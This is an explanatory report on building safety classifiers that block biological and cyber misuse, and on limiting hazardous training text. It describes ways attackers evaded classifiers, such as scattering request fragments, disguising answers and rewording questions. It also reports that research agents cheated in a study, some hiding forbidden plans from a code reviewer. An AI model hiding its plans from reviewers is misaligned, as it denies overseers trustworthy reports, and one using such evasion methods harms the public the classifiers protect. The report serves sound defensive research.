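# Building safety classifiers for biological and cyber content without generating hazardous examples

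## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a hazardous example

A safety classifier is a model that reads a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or both, and scores how likely the content is to fall in a forbidden category. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots, chiefly to withhold help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Many of the classifiers are trained on examples, and in these subjects the examples of what to block can be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a model without safety training to write many of them. Whether a developer could build a classifier without such text depends on what the classifier has to do and what counts as hazardous.

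Companies also train the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but some attempts get past that training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round its refusals, and that adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. The difference is large, though Anthropic both generated the attacks and reported the results.

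When a classifier flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for requests flagged by a biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar one for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose high-risk cyber traffic goes to the older GPT-5.2.

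### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's request. It can act before the chatbot starts to answer, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would contain. An output classifier checks the answer, where most of the danger is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output classifier that gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

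Some answers, such as "Yes, the second one, for about forty minutes", can't be judged without the question, so an exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with separate input and output classifiers by paying people to attack both. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was roughly half as high, though a rate based on only two vulnerabilities is uncertain. It also cost 50% more to run.

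To save money, companies put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe for the first stage. This is a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, which are numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger model to check. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's first stage for biology only decides whether the content is about biology at all. Developers could build that stage from ordinary textbooks, without hazardous examples. They would need hazardous examples, if at all, for the second stage, which has to separate dangerous biology from the rest.

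### From a score to a block

The classifier's raw output is a number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who work at Google DeepMind, write the decision as a rule:

block if σ(f(x) + b) > τ

Here f(x) is the raw score of the text x, b is a constant that the classifier learns in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The builder chooses the threshold τ. A text that scores 0.7 triggers the safeguard if τ is 0.5 but not if τ is 0.9. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also more harmless ones.

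Two rates measure a classifier's performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports the detection rate as "recall", while *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) reports the complements of the two rates, a missed-attack rate and a benign pass rate.

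Neither rate shows how many people a classifier will bother, because that depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and ten of them are harmful (an invented figure, for the arithmetic). A classifier with a 95% detection rate catches nine or ten of the ten. The false-positive rate decides everything else:

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of all flags |
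|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 1 in 54 |

A 5% error rate would make the product unusable for many people. The lower two rows correspond to real systems. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small for the increase to be statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05% of a month's Claude traffic. That figure includes harmful traffic, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so it serves as a false-positive rate. Even at that rate, 53 of every 54 flags would be mistakes on the invented numbers.

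Builders set their thresholds with this in mind. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of errors in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. In the example of a million requests, ten of which are attacks, each percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 false alarms, and each missed attack adds ten percentage points to the miss rate. The weighting therefore treats one missed attack as about as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

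### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a very simple input classifier for biology. It was trained on 600 requests, of which 300 asked for toxin designs and were labelled "harmful", and 300 asked for designs of ordinary proteins and were labelled "harmless". A language model already trained on biomedical papers turns each request into a long list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

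Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each example is the negative natural logarithm of the score the classifier gave to the correct label. If it scores a harmful request at 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it scores it at 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. After many small corrections, the classifier relies on whatever features distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

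A classifier may learn a feature that separates its training examples but doesn't indicate harm. In one test, the scores for two sets of requests drawn from the same protein database separated almost perfectly, and nobody had to write a harmful answer. But those sets are far easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless requests to a working chatbot. A classifier that had only learned to react to the word "toxin" might do well on such a test and then block a pharmacology student. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues call it essential to specify what is permitted as well as what is forbidden, and they add large pools of harmless text to the training data.

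Some classifiers work without labelled harmful examples. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that is given natural-language rules on what is forbidden and allowed each time it classifies a text, and reasons from those rules. An anomaly detector learns only from benign text and flags text that looks different.

### Why biology and cyber are hard

Anthropic's standard example of a policy allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The word "gas" is enough to tell the two apart. Most of biology and computer security is harder to classify because it is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives two medical examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. In security, a defender who scans a company's code for weaknesses is doing what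 an attacker would do first.

For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four grades:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware, offers attackers far more than it offers defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system at its owner's invitation.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes listing the services that an organisation exposes to the public internet.
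- Benign use covers such things as fixing known bugs and studying for a security certificate.

The classifiers aim to block the first two grades. They also block much of the third as a safety margin. Anthropic accepts blocking these probably harmless requests so that the classifiers miss fewer harmful ones.

False alarms therefore fall more heavily on people who work in security or biology, and a low average rate can hide this. When Kramár and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It also missed 16% of short, plainly worded attacks. Biologists were affected even more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running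 joke. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a software company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims a 60% cut in cyber false positives, in part because the new model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write the code that exploits them. Some of that gain therefore came from a change in policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Because a policy determines what counts as a false positive, two companies' rates are comparable only if their policies are.

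Sometimes the difference between a scientist and an attacker lies outside the text of a request, so no amount of hazardous training text would help a classifier tell them apart. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes how a biology classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic could not determine whether the aim was benign, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company closed the accounts because the research was sensitive and the users had concealed what they were doing. For cyber content, both Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their classifiers for vetted security professionals.

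### Grades of hazardous text

A hazardous example is a harmful request or a harmful answer used to train or test a classifier. Requests and answers differ greatly in how dangerous they are. An illustrative policy might forbid help with tempering chocolate, the heating and cooling that makes a bar glossy.

Suppose the harmful request is "How do I temper dark chocolate?" The question shows what the asker wants but teaches a reader almost nothing. A vague answer would be to melt the chocolate, cool it and warm it again slightly. That is true, but most people who tried to follow it would end up with a dull, streaky bar. A detailed and correct answer would enable a beginner to do it by giving the three temperatures, describing how to test a sample on a knife, and listing what goes wrong and how to rescue it.

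Sharma and colleagues set the same boundary. They argue that a language model can give a non-expert serious help with a weapon only if its answers are detailed, correct and specific, and it gives such answers reliably across most of the steps involved, because a non-expert cannot spot the errors. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by having language models list the points that a full answer to a question would contain. An answer counts as harmful if it covers at least half as many of those points as the answer of a model without safeguards, so if that model's answer covers ten points, an answer that covers five is harmful.

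A text gets the same grade regardless of who wrote it. A request that includes a full laboratory protocol and asks for corrections is as dangerous as a detailed answer. Detailed text can also be wrong. For example, a chocolate recipe with three wrong temperatures looks just like a good one but is useless.

### Three readings of "without generating hazardous examples"

Because the grades differ so much, the phrase can mean three things, from the loosest to the strictest:

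1. Nobody generates harmful answers, though builders may generate harmful requests.
2. Nobody generates hazardous text of either kind, though builders may use text that already exists.
3. Builders use no hazardous text at all, in training or in testing.

All three concern what the classifier's builder makes or handles. The underlying language model's pretraining data may still have included hazardous text. Sharma and colleagues' method satisfies none of the three, because a helpful-only model (one trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests) writes both the requests and the answers.

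Reading 1 gives up little and removes most of the danger, because a request without an answer teaches very little. The 600 requests in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* satisfy it when used as training data, but testing can still violate it. Kramár and colleagues study classifiers that see only the request, yet to confirm that a set of rewritten test requests was still harmful, they had a model answer them and an automated judge check that the answers were harmful.

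Under reading 2, a builder could use published papers or old records of attacks, such as the roughly 7,000 exchanges on which Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes. Neither source requires generating anything new. But a model originally wrote the answers in those records, and collecting scattered dangerous material in one file creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, even if every piece was already public.

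Under Reading 3, the builder has only written policies and benign text. The builder can still compute the false-positive rate as exactly as before, because it requires only harmless items. But the detection rate is the fraction of harmful test items that the classifier flags, so it can't be computed when the test contains none.

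## Training on hazardous text written by a helpful-only model

Anthropic's method for building a safety classifier turns a short set of written rules into a large collection of labelled conversations, many of which a language model wrote. Sharma and colleagues describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* but leave out some details for security. Using machine-written text let them adapt the classifiers quickly when testing exposed a weakness, without collecting data by hand. However, the method requires someone to run a model that will write the forbidden material.

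### From written rules to training data

The written policy lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list is short and includes topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. The far longer harmless list covers school chemistry, cleaning products and baking. It also includes crimes such as forging money, because this classifier only has to catch chemical weapons. The lists contain no methods, and Anthropic printed the full policy in the paper.

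Next, a helpful-only model writes requests that span the topics in both halves. Harmful requests enter the training data here.

The same model then answers the requests, and this step introduces most of the danger. If the policy prohibited tempering chocolate, for example, the model would write many complete recipes, including temperatures.

A helpful-only model still sometimes refuses or drifts off topic. If those answers stayed among the examples labeled harmful, the classifier would learn to block refusals, so another language model finds and removes them. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. They don't describe checking whether the harmful answers are correct. The classifier learns what this model's harmful answers look like, whether or not they are correct, so incorrect answers alone might train it just as well. This would be worth testing, because a file of incorrect recipes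 is much less dangerous to keep.

Language models then make altered copies of the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, adding different system prompts and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, often several at once. The copies add no new dangerous facts, but they multiply the hazardous text and teach the classifier to recognise a forbidden subject even when it is disguised.

Finally, a helpful-only model can play the attacker. Given a forbidden request from the earlier steps and descriptions of known tricks, it outlines a conversation of several turns and then fills in the outline. Other helpful-only models judge whether the attack drew out a harmful answer. At first, many attacks that passed had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues then kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped with a helpful-only model's answer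 to the question asked directly, and added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects. Together, these attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training data.

This last step turned out to be optional. It helped an earlier prototype, but the classifiers that blocked 95% of attacks were trained without it, because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics and interfered with training.

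### Training the two classifiers

Both classifiers in the main test started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that had only been pretrained on general text. Sharma and colleagues also tried starting from a safety-trained version and from a helpful-only version, but both made worse classifiers, even though a helpful-only model is useful for writing training examples. They suspect that further training leaves habits that interfere with classification. For instance, a safety-trained model may treat any talk of explosives as harmful when the policy forbids only chemical weapons.

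The input classifier reads the conversation inside a template that describes the task, and training teaches it to complete the template with the right verdict. The output classifier has to give a score after every token, which calls for a different formula. Its training minimises

loss = λ · NTP(t₁ … t_T) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), with k running from 1 to T

Here t₁ … t_T are the tokens of an answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the classifier's score after the first k tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the same logarithmic penalty that the toxin classifier used, applied here at every token. Suppose a harmful answer has four tokens and the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The penalties are about 2.3, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Most of the total comes from the first two tokens, possibly before anything harmful has appeared, so training pushes the classifier to predict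 the whole answer's label early.

The way the score is computed changes as training goes on:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ))

The raw score at token k is zₖ, and σ again maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At the start, each token's penalty depends only on its own score, which keeps training stable. By the end, it depends on the highest score so far. This matches the system in use, which can't take back a decision to stop an answer. If a harmless answer gets the scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its total penalty is about 1.6 at the start of training and about 3.7 at the end, because the one false alarm now counts again at every later token.

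The remaining term, NTP, is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token of the text, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include it as a regulariser, to discourage the model from fitting its training labels too closely. But the formula applies it to harmful answers as well as harmless ones, and language models learn to write by predicting text token by token. The output classifier is therefore also trained to produce the answers it has to block, to an extent that depends on λ.

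### What the 2025 classifiers achieved

The 95% figure, against 14% without classifiers, comes from attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the attacks by combining techniques, and held out 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. Because the policy covered chemical weapons in detail, the test shows that the classifiers recognise a listed hazard when the attack technique is new. It provides little evidence about how they handle hazards that the policy omits.

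The guarded system refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. The computing estimate is based on list prices and a sample of real conversations, which averaged about 19,000 tokens of user input and 600 tokens of output from Claude. Refusals were more common in chemistry. Claude alone refused 3.6% of a set of chemistry conversations with ordinary users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate reached 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions.

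A classifier that stops an answer partway could act too late. When Sharma and colleagues cut each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, 117 of 10,000 attacks had already produced something harmful.

They also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so they could not have sold it in that form.

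About 14% of a sample of prompts from that contest succeeded against Claude's own safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. By this rough comparison, the input classifier made most of the difference. Input classifiers learn mainly from requests, so a builder who refused to generate any harmful answers could still train one.

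The comparison somewhat overstates the input classifier's contribution, because the output classifier came second and could only catch what the first had let through, and the prompts came from people who had already faced both. Still, it suggests that the most dangerous training data provided less than half of the protection.

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate also rose substantially as Sharma and colleagues trained on larger shares of their data. It rose with bigger classifiers and more kinds of altered copy as well. The fine-tuned classifiers beat three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given instructions in a prompt. The data-scaling experiments varied the size of the whole dataset, so they don't show whether the classifiers needed more harmful text or more harmless text. Harmless text clearly mattered, since leaving out the examples written from the harmless half of the policy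 reduced robustness by more than 40%.

### The 2026 system

Further testing found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through a long harmless text, where the input classifier missed them. They could also get the chatbot to disguise its answer, so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question, failed to flag it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier.

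Two such tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other, so a dangerous answer obtained this way is more likely to be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier was the input classifier run on whole exchanges, with no special training. This hints that a classifier can judge answers after learning mostly from requests, which would help anyone who wants to generate harmful requests but no harmful answers. The test isn't clean, because the input in a long conversation also includes the chatbot's earlier answers.

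To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier, which then received only about 10% of traffic. This cut compute by a factor of 5.4, although much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. They then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

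The probe's training formula fixes a problem with the 2025 formula. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about cocoa butter, after which one explains tempering and the other covers the history of chocolate. The older penalty pulls the shared paragraph's score up in the tempering answer and down in the history answer, so the score settles around 0.5. The probe's formula weights the penalty at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Low-scoring tokens get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared paragraph low with little penalty. Confident false alarms get a lot of weight.

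Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs with paid attackers and on Claude's traffic:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

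The advertised 40-fold saving compares the last row with the second. The saving against the 2025 design is about 29-fold, still very large. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 5 in the last row comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

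Cunningham and colleagues mainly say of their training data that they followed the 2025 method, with a policy covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe needed only about a quarter of the exchanges, and adding more made no difference, whereas the full-sized classifiers of 2025 kept improving with more data. The training data also seems to have included records of real attacks, because the test set includes only attackers whose exchanges were never used for training. Anthropic's August 2026 update of the Fable 5 biology classifier followed broadly the same method.

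### The risks of making and keeping the text

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts information hazards into types, two of which describe the danger in such a dataset. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent, even if it is already public, because a person who wants to do harm has countless options and a shortlist saves a long search.

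The harmful answers in a training set are data hazards, and the harmful requests are mostly attention hazards, since they show a reader which questions are worth asking. The collection is more useful to an attacker than its parts because specialists chose the topics, a model wrote requests and answers for each of them, and a filter removed the refusals.

Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard, so the danger also depends on how accurate the model's answers are. A weak model's answers may be mostly wrong, but the same pipeline run with a better model produces a more dangerous file.

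An illustration by Sharma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a leak would help a non-expert. They imagine a 50-step scientific process in which a non-expert helped by a helpful-only model has a 95% chance of completing each step, and so about an 8% chance of completing all 50. With classifiers in place, that 8% falls by about five orders of magnitude. A leaked file of the harmful answers bypasses the classifiers, so someone who has it again has a 95% chance at each step it covers. However, the illustration assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps aren't, and a file can't answer follow-up questions.

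The helpful-only model is more dangerous than the text it writes because it can answer follow-up questions. Anthropic offered attackers up to $15,000 for a method that would make the guarded chatbot behave like a model without safeguards. Anyone who obtains the helpful-only model doesn't need such a method. The model also has to stay available to the team for as long as the company keeps retraining, because in the 2025 method it writes the requests and the answers, plays the attacker, judges the attacks and supplies the reference answers for grading.

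The dataset is harder to keep secure than the helpful-only model that wrote it. Anyone who obtains the dataset can use it without special hardware, and copies of training data tend to accumulate in backups and in folders of samples saved for inspection.

People also have to read some of the hazardous text. Sharma and colleagues reviewed by hand some of the answers that their automatic grader had marked as harmful, and found harmless ones among them. Reviewers must know enough to tell the difference, and they learn more from what they read. Bostrom lists a related hazard, that knowing something can make a person a target. Anthropic seems to take exposure seriously, since it gave outside attackers ten questions that it did not consider information hazards in themselves.

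The law also sets limits. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, and the government has long read it as covering data that private citizens work out for themselves. It isn't obvious how that applies to text from a language model. In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Building a safeguard is presumably a reasonable excuse, but a small developer would want a lawyer to confirm it.

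### When the developer's model can already write the text

A large developer has a good reply to most of this, which is that it has already taken on the risk. Its model can write the harmful answers at any time. A thief who steals the helpful-only model has no need of the dataset, and the developer would keep such a model anyway, to find out what its chatbot could do without refusals. The dataset adds risk only if it escapes when the model doesn't:

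added risk = probability that the dataset leaks and the model doesn't × harm from the dataset

If the same few people guard both in the same way, that probability is small. The benefit is large, judging by Anthropic's tests.

The reply is persuasive for a company with good security. It is weaker when the dataset is shared more widely than the model, for instance with contractors who check labels. It also gets weaker with time, because a company may delete an old helpful-only model but forget to delete the text it wrote.

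Some by-products are more useful to an attacker than any single answer from the model. For grading, Sharma and colleagues merge the key points of five answers from a helpful-only model to each question into one checklist. A point that recurs across several answers is more likely to be right than one that appears once. A non-expert with a single answer can't tell which parts to trust, and the checklist would partly help them do so.

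The reply fails for an outside developer. Suppose a university group wants to build a classifier for another company's chatbot. The chatbot will refuse to write the examples, so the group has to borrow a helpful-only model or strip the safety training from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Either way, the group gains a capability it lacked, and probably protects it less well than a large company would. If the group used an open-weight model, it can fairly say that anyone else could have done the same. That argument is stronger for the individual answers than for a sorted collection of them, which remains an attention hazard.

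This approach also fails for a developer that has deliberately kept dangerous knowledge out of its model's training data. The model can't write convincing harmful answers, and bringing them in from elsewhere would undo part of the precaution.

### AI agents as classifier builders

The same problem arises inside a large company when the builder is an AI agent that the company would otherwise keep away from weapons material. Anthropic wants agents to take over more of its safety research. In a post on its Alignment Science blog, it argues that when researchers work on well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer ones that need human judgement. Building a classifier is among the best-specified tasks in safety research, since there is a written policy to follow and two error rates to reduce.

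*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that already does similar work, starting from one example of a chatbot misbehaving. The agent guesses what kinds of request cause the problem, writes 20 harmful requests and 20 benign counterparts for each guess, looks at how the chatbot responds and guesses again. Ten rounds of five or six guesses yield 1,000 to 1,200 harmful requests. The agent then fine-tunes the chatbot, adjusting the mix of data to try to make it fail on fewer than 5% of the harmful requests without refusing too many of the benign ones.

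A3, an agent described by Zhang and colleagues, repairs chatbots rather than building classifiers, but much of the data work is the same. One of the three problems they tackled was a type of attack combining several tricks. A simpler method, which generated requests without adapting to the results, left failure rates of 19% and 13% on two test sets. A3's training requires harmful requests but no harmful answers, because the aim is to teach good answers. Testing does involve harmful answers, because the agent finds the chatbot's failures by letting them happen.

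*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a larger study that gives agents more freedom. Anthropic's blog published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study assigns teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small models, including vulnerability to attacks on their safety training. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour and receives a score.

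The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which human researchers also proposed methods, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries. They also limit their claims to faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

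In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used simple templates and public datasets to write about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. None of these experiments involved a classifier for weapons, but they show that agents can now write and refine training data.

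An ordinary Claude agent's own safeguards would interfere with building a weapons classifier. The agent is trained to refuse requests for hazardous text, and another classifier might cut it off partway through an answer. The developer would have to either give the agent a helpful-only model as a tool or remove the agent's own safety training, and would also have to let the agent read the dataset.

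The agents' behavior in the larger study is a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which was fairly harmless. In eight, or about one attempt in 200, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code, although Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In their study, a disguised plan could at worst produce a misleading score, but a single one could do more damage if the agent could ask a helpful-only model about weapons.

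The study also contains a partial solution. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program ran the tests and returned only scores, and the operating system kept the agents out of the files for the final test. Chen and colleagues did this to stop the agents from tailoring their methods to the test, but the same setup would work for hazardous text. An agent could write the policy and the instructions, and a sealed system could run the helpful-only model, filter its text, train the classifier and report the two error rates for each topic.

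The agent would be unable to look at mistakes in the generated text. Sharma and colleagues found that many of their generated attacks no longer answered the original question, and that some of their supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics. An agent that sees only scores would notice that the classifier had got worse, but would struggle to work out why.

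## Whether recognising a hazard requires the ability to produce it

A sealed system keeps hazardous text away from the people and agents who build a classifier, but the classifier still learns from that text. If a model must encode the content of dangerous instructions to recognise them, every good classifier contains dangerous knowledge, however carefully its builders handled the data.

This worry combines two claims. The first is that a classifier must contain the knowledge needed to produce the hazard it recognises. If so, its builders can't avoid hazardous material, because that knowledge has to come from the training examples or the model they start from. The second is that anyone with a copy of the classifier can turn it into a tool for producing the hazard, which would make a leaked classifier dangerous even if its builders used only harmless text.

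A well-run website can recognise a user's password without storing it, so the first claim is false. The website stores a scrambled version, which is enough to check a guess but which nobody can directly unscramble. Whether the second claim is true depends on the password. A thief who steals the scrambled version can find a four-digit password by scrambling all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results, but can't do the same for a password of twenty random letters.

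### Recognising an attempt and judging whether it would work

Suppose the policy forbids help with tempering chocolate, and an answer lists three temperatures. Someone who has never cooked could tell from the vocabulary and layout that the answer is meant to teach tempering. To judge whether following it would produce a glossy bar, they would have to know the right temperatures or test the ones listed.

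A blocking classifier mainly has to recognise hazardous content, which is easier than checking whether the content is correct. Blocking a recipe with the wrong temperatures does no harm, since the policy forbids the right recipe too. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to judge whether anyone in the conversation seeks or gives information that could help cause mass harm with chemicals. The instructions don't require it to check the chemistry. The classifier must also flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher and any text too garbled to understand, and knowing how to make a weapon wouldn't help with either.

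One odd result suggests that the trained classifiers flag answers without judging whether the instructions in them would work. The output classifiers did better on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar attacks made the chatbot's answers worse, and that the classifiers were more likely to flag worse answers. A classifier that judged whether instructions would work should have been less likely to flag them. The researchers also suggest that the techniques may have been new only to the input classifiers, in which case there was no reason to expect the output classifiers to do worse.

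A classifier does need some knowledge of what works. The chemical-weapons policy permits very basic or vague information, so the classifier has to tell a vague answer from a detailed one. It can mostly do that by noticing quantities, equipment and settings, whether or not they are correct. Disguised text is harder to recognise. A text might describe warming and cooling "the brown paste" without mentioning chocolate, and the classifier would have to know that this sequence of steps is tempering. That is part of what a chocolatier knows, but the classifier wouldn't need to know the temperatures. Such disguises matter in practice because rewording harmful questions to sound innocent was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports from Anthropic's paid contest.

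The other main strategy was to elicit very long answers, which exploited the grader rather than the classifier by collecting points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concede that their checklists sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from information someone could act on. So the people who grade a classifier's tests most need to know whether instructions would work, and even their automatic grader made mistakes in judging this.

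### Fluency without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with those who do it. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In an experiment he published in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins, although he could not have built or run a detector.

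This is encouraging for anyone who wants a classifier that can recognise hazardous content but can't produce it. A person with Collins's kind of fluency could recognise a conversation about building a detector, follow it and notice when someone was avoiding the subject.

The comparison has limits. Collins became fluent by listening to practitioners for years, and a classifier also has to learn a field's language from somewhere. Textbooks, safety manuals and writing on arms control would cover a lot of it, but perhaps not the forbidden part. Collins's case also shows only that someone can recognise expertise without being able to practise it, while a classifier's builder needs a model that can recognise hazardous instructions without being able to write them. Much of what Collins lacked was manual skill and judgement that physicists pick up at the bench and never write down. Written instructions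 are part of a field's language, so a model as fluent as Collins might write usable ones even though it could never carry them out.

### What language models can judge and what they can write

Research on language models first drew attention to the opposite gap, in which a model writes well and judges badly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. In one version of each task they wrote an answer, and in the other they picked the right answer from several. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models matched or beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking. Performance at picking depended heavily on the wrong answers offered. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a document, it was right every time if the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time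 if they were subtly wrong.

These models are long out of date. The study compared them with humans, so it doesn't show that a model judges worse than it writes, and in its image tests models were more accurate at picking than at generating. But the results do cast doubt on one assumption behind the use of helpful-only models, that a model able to write a dangerous answer is also good at distinguishing it from a similar answer that isn't dangerous.

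Later work has mostly found that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the recurring result in a large literature, but notes an exception in which models were better at writing software checks than at identifying which of someone else's checks were correct. It also finds that models omit acceptable answers when asked to list them all, which is a different task from judging a given answer. This gives safety teams a reason to be wary of a model-written list of everything forbidden.

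Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can judge answers it can't write, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Their test was to find a Hamiltonian cycle in a network of points joined by lines, which is a round trip that follows the lines and visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is quick, but finding one can take a very long time. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to score correct trips above incorrect ones, and it ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on new networks. When they had the same model write trips, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

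The result is more surprising because the model's score came from its own writing probabilities. For a problem x and an answer y, the score was

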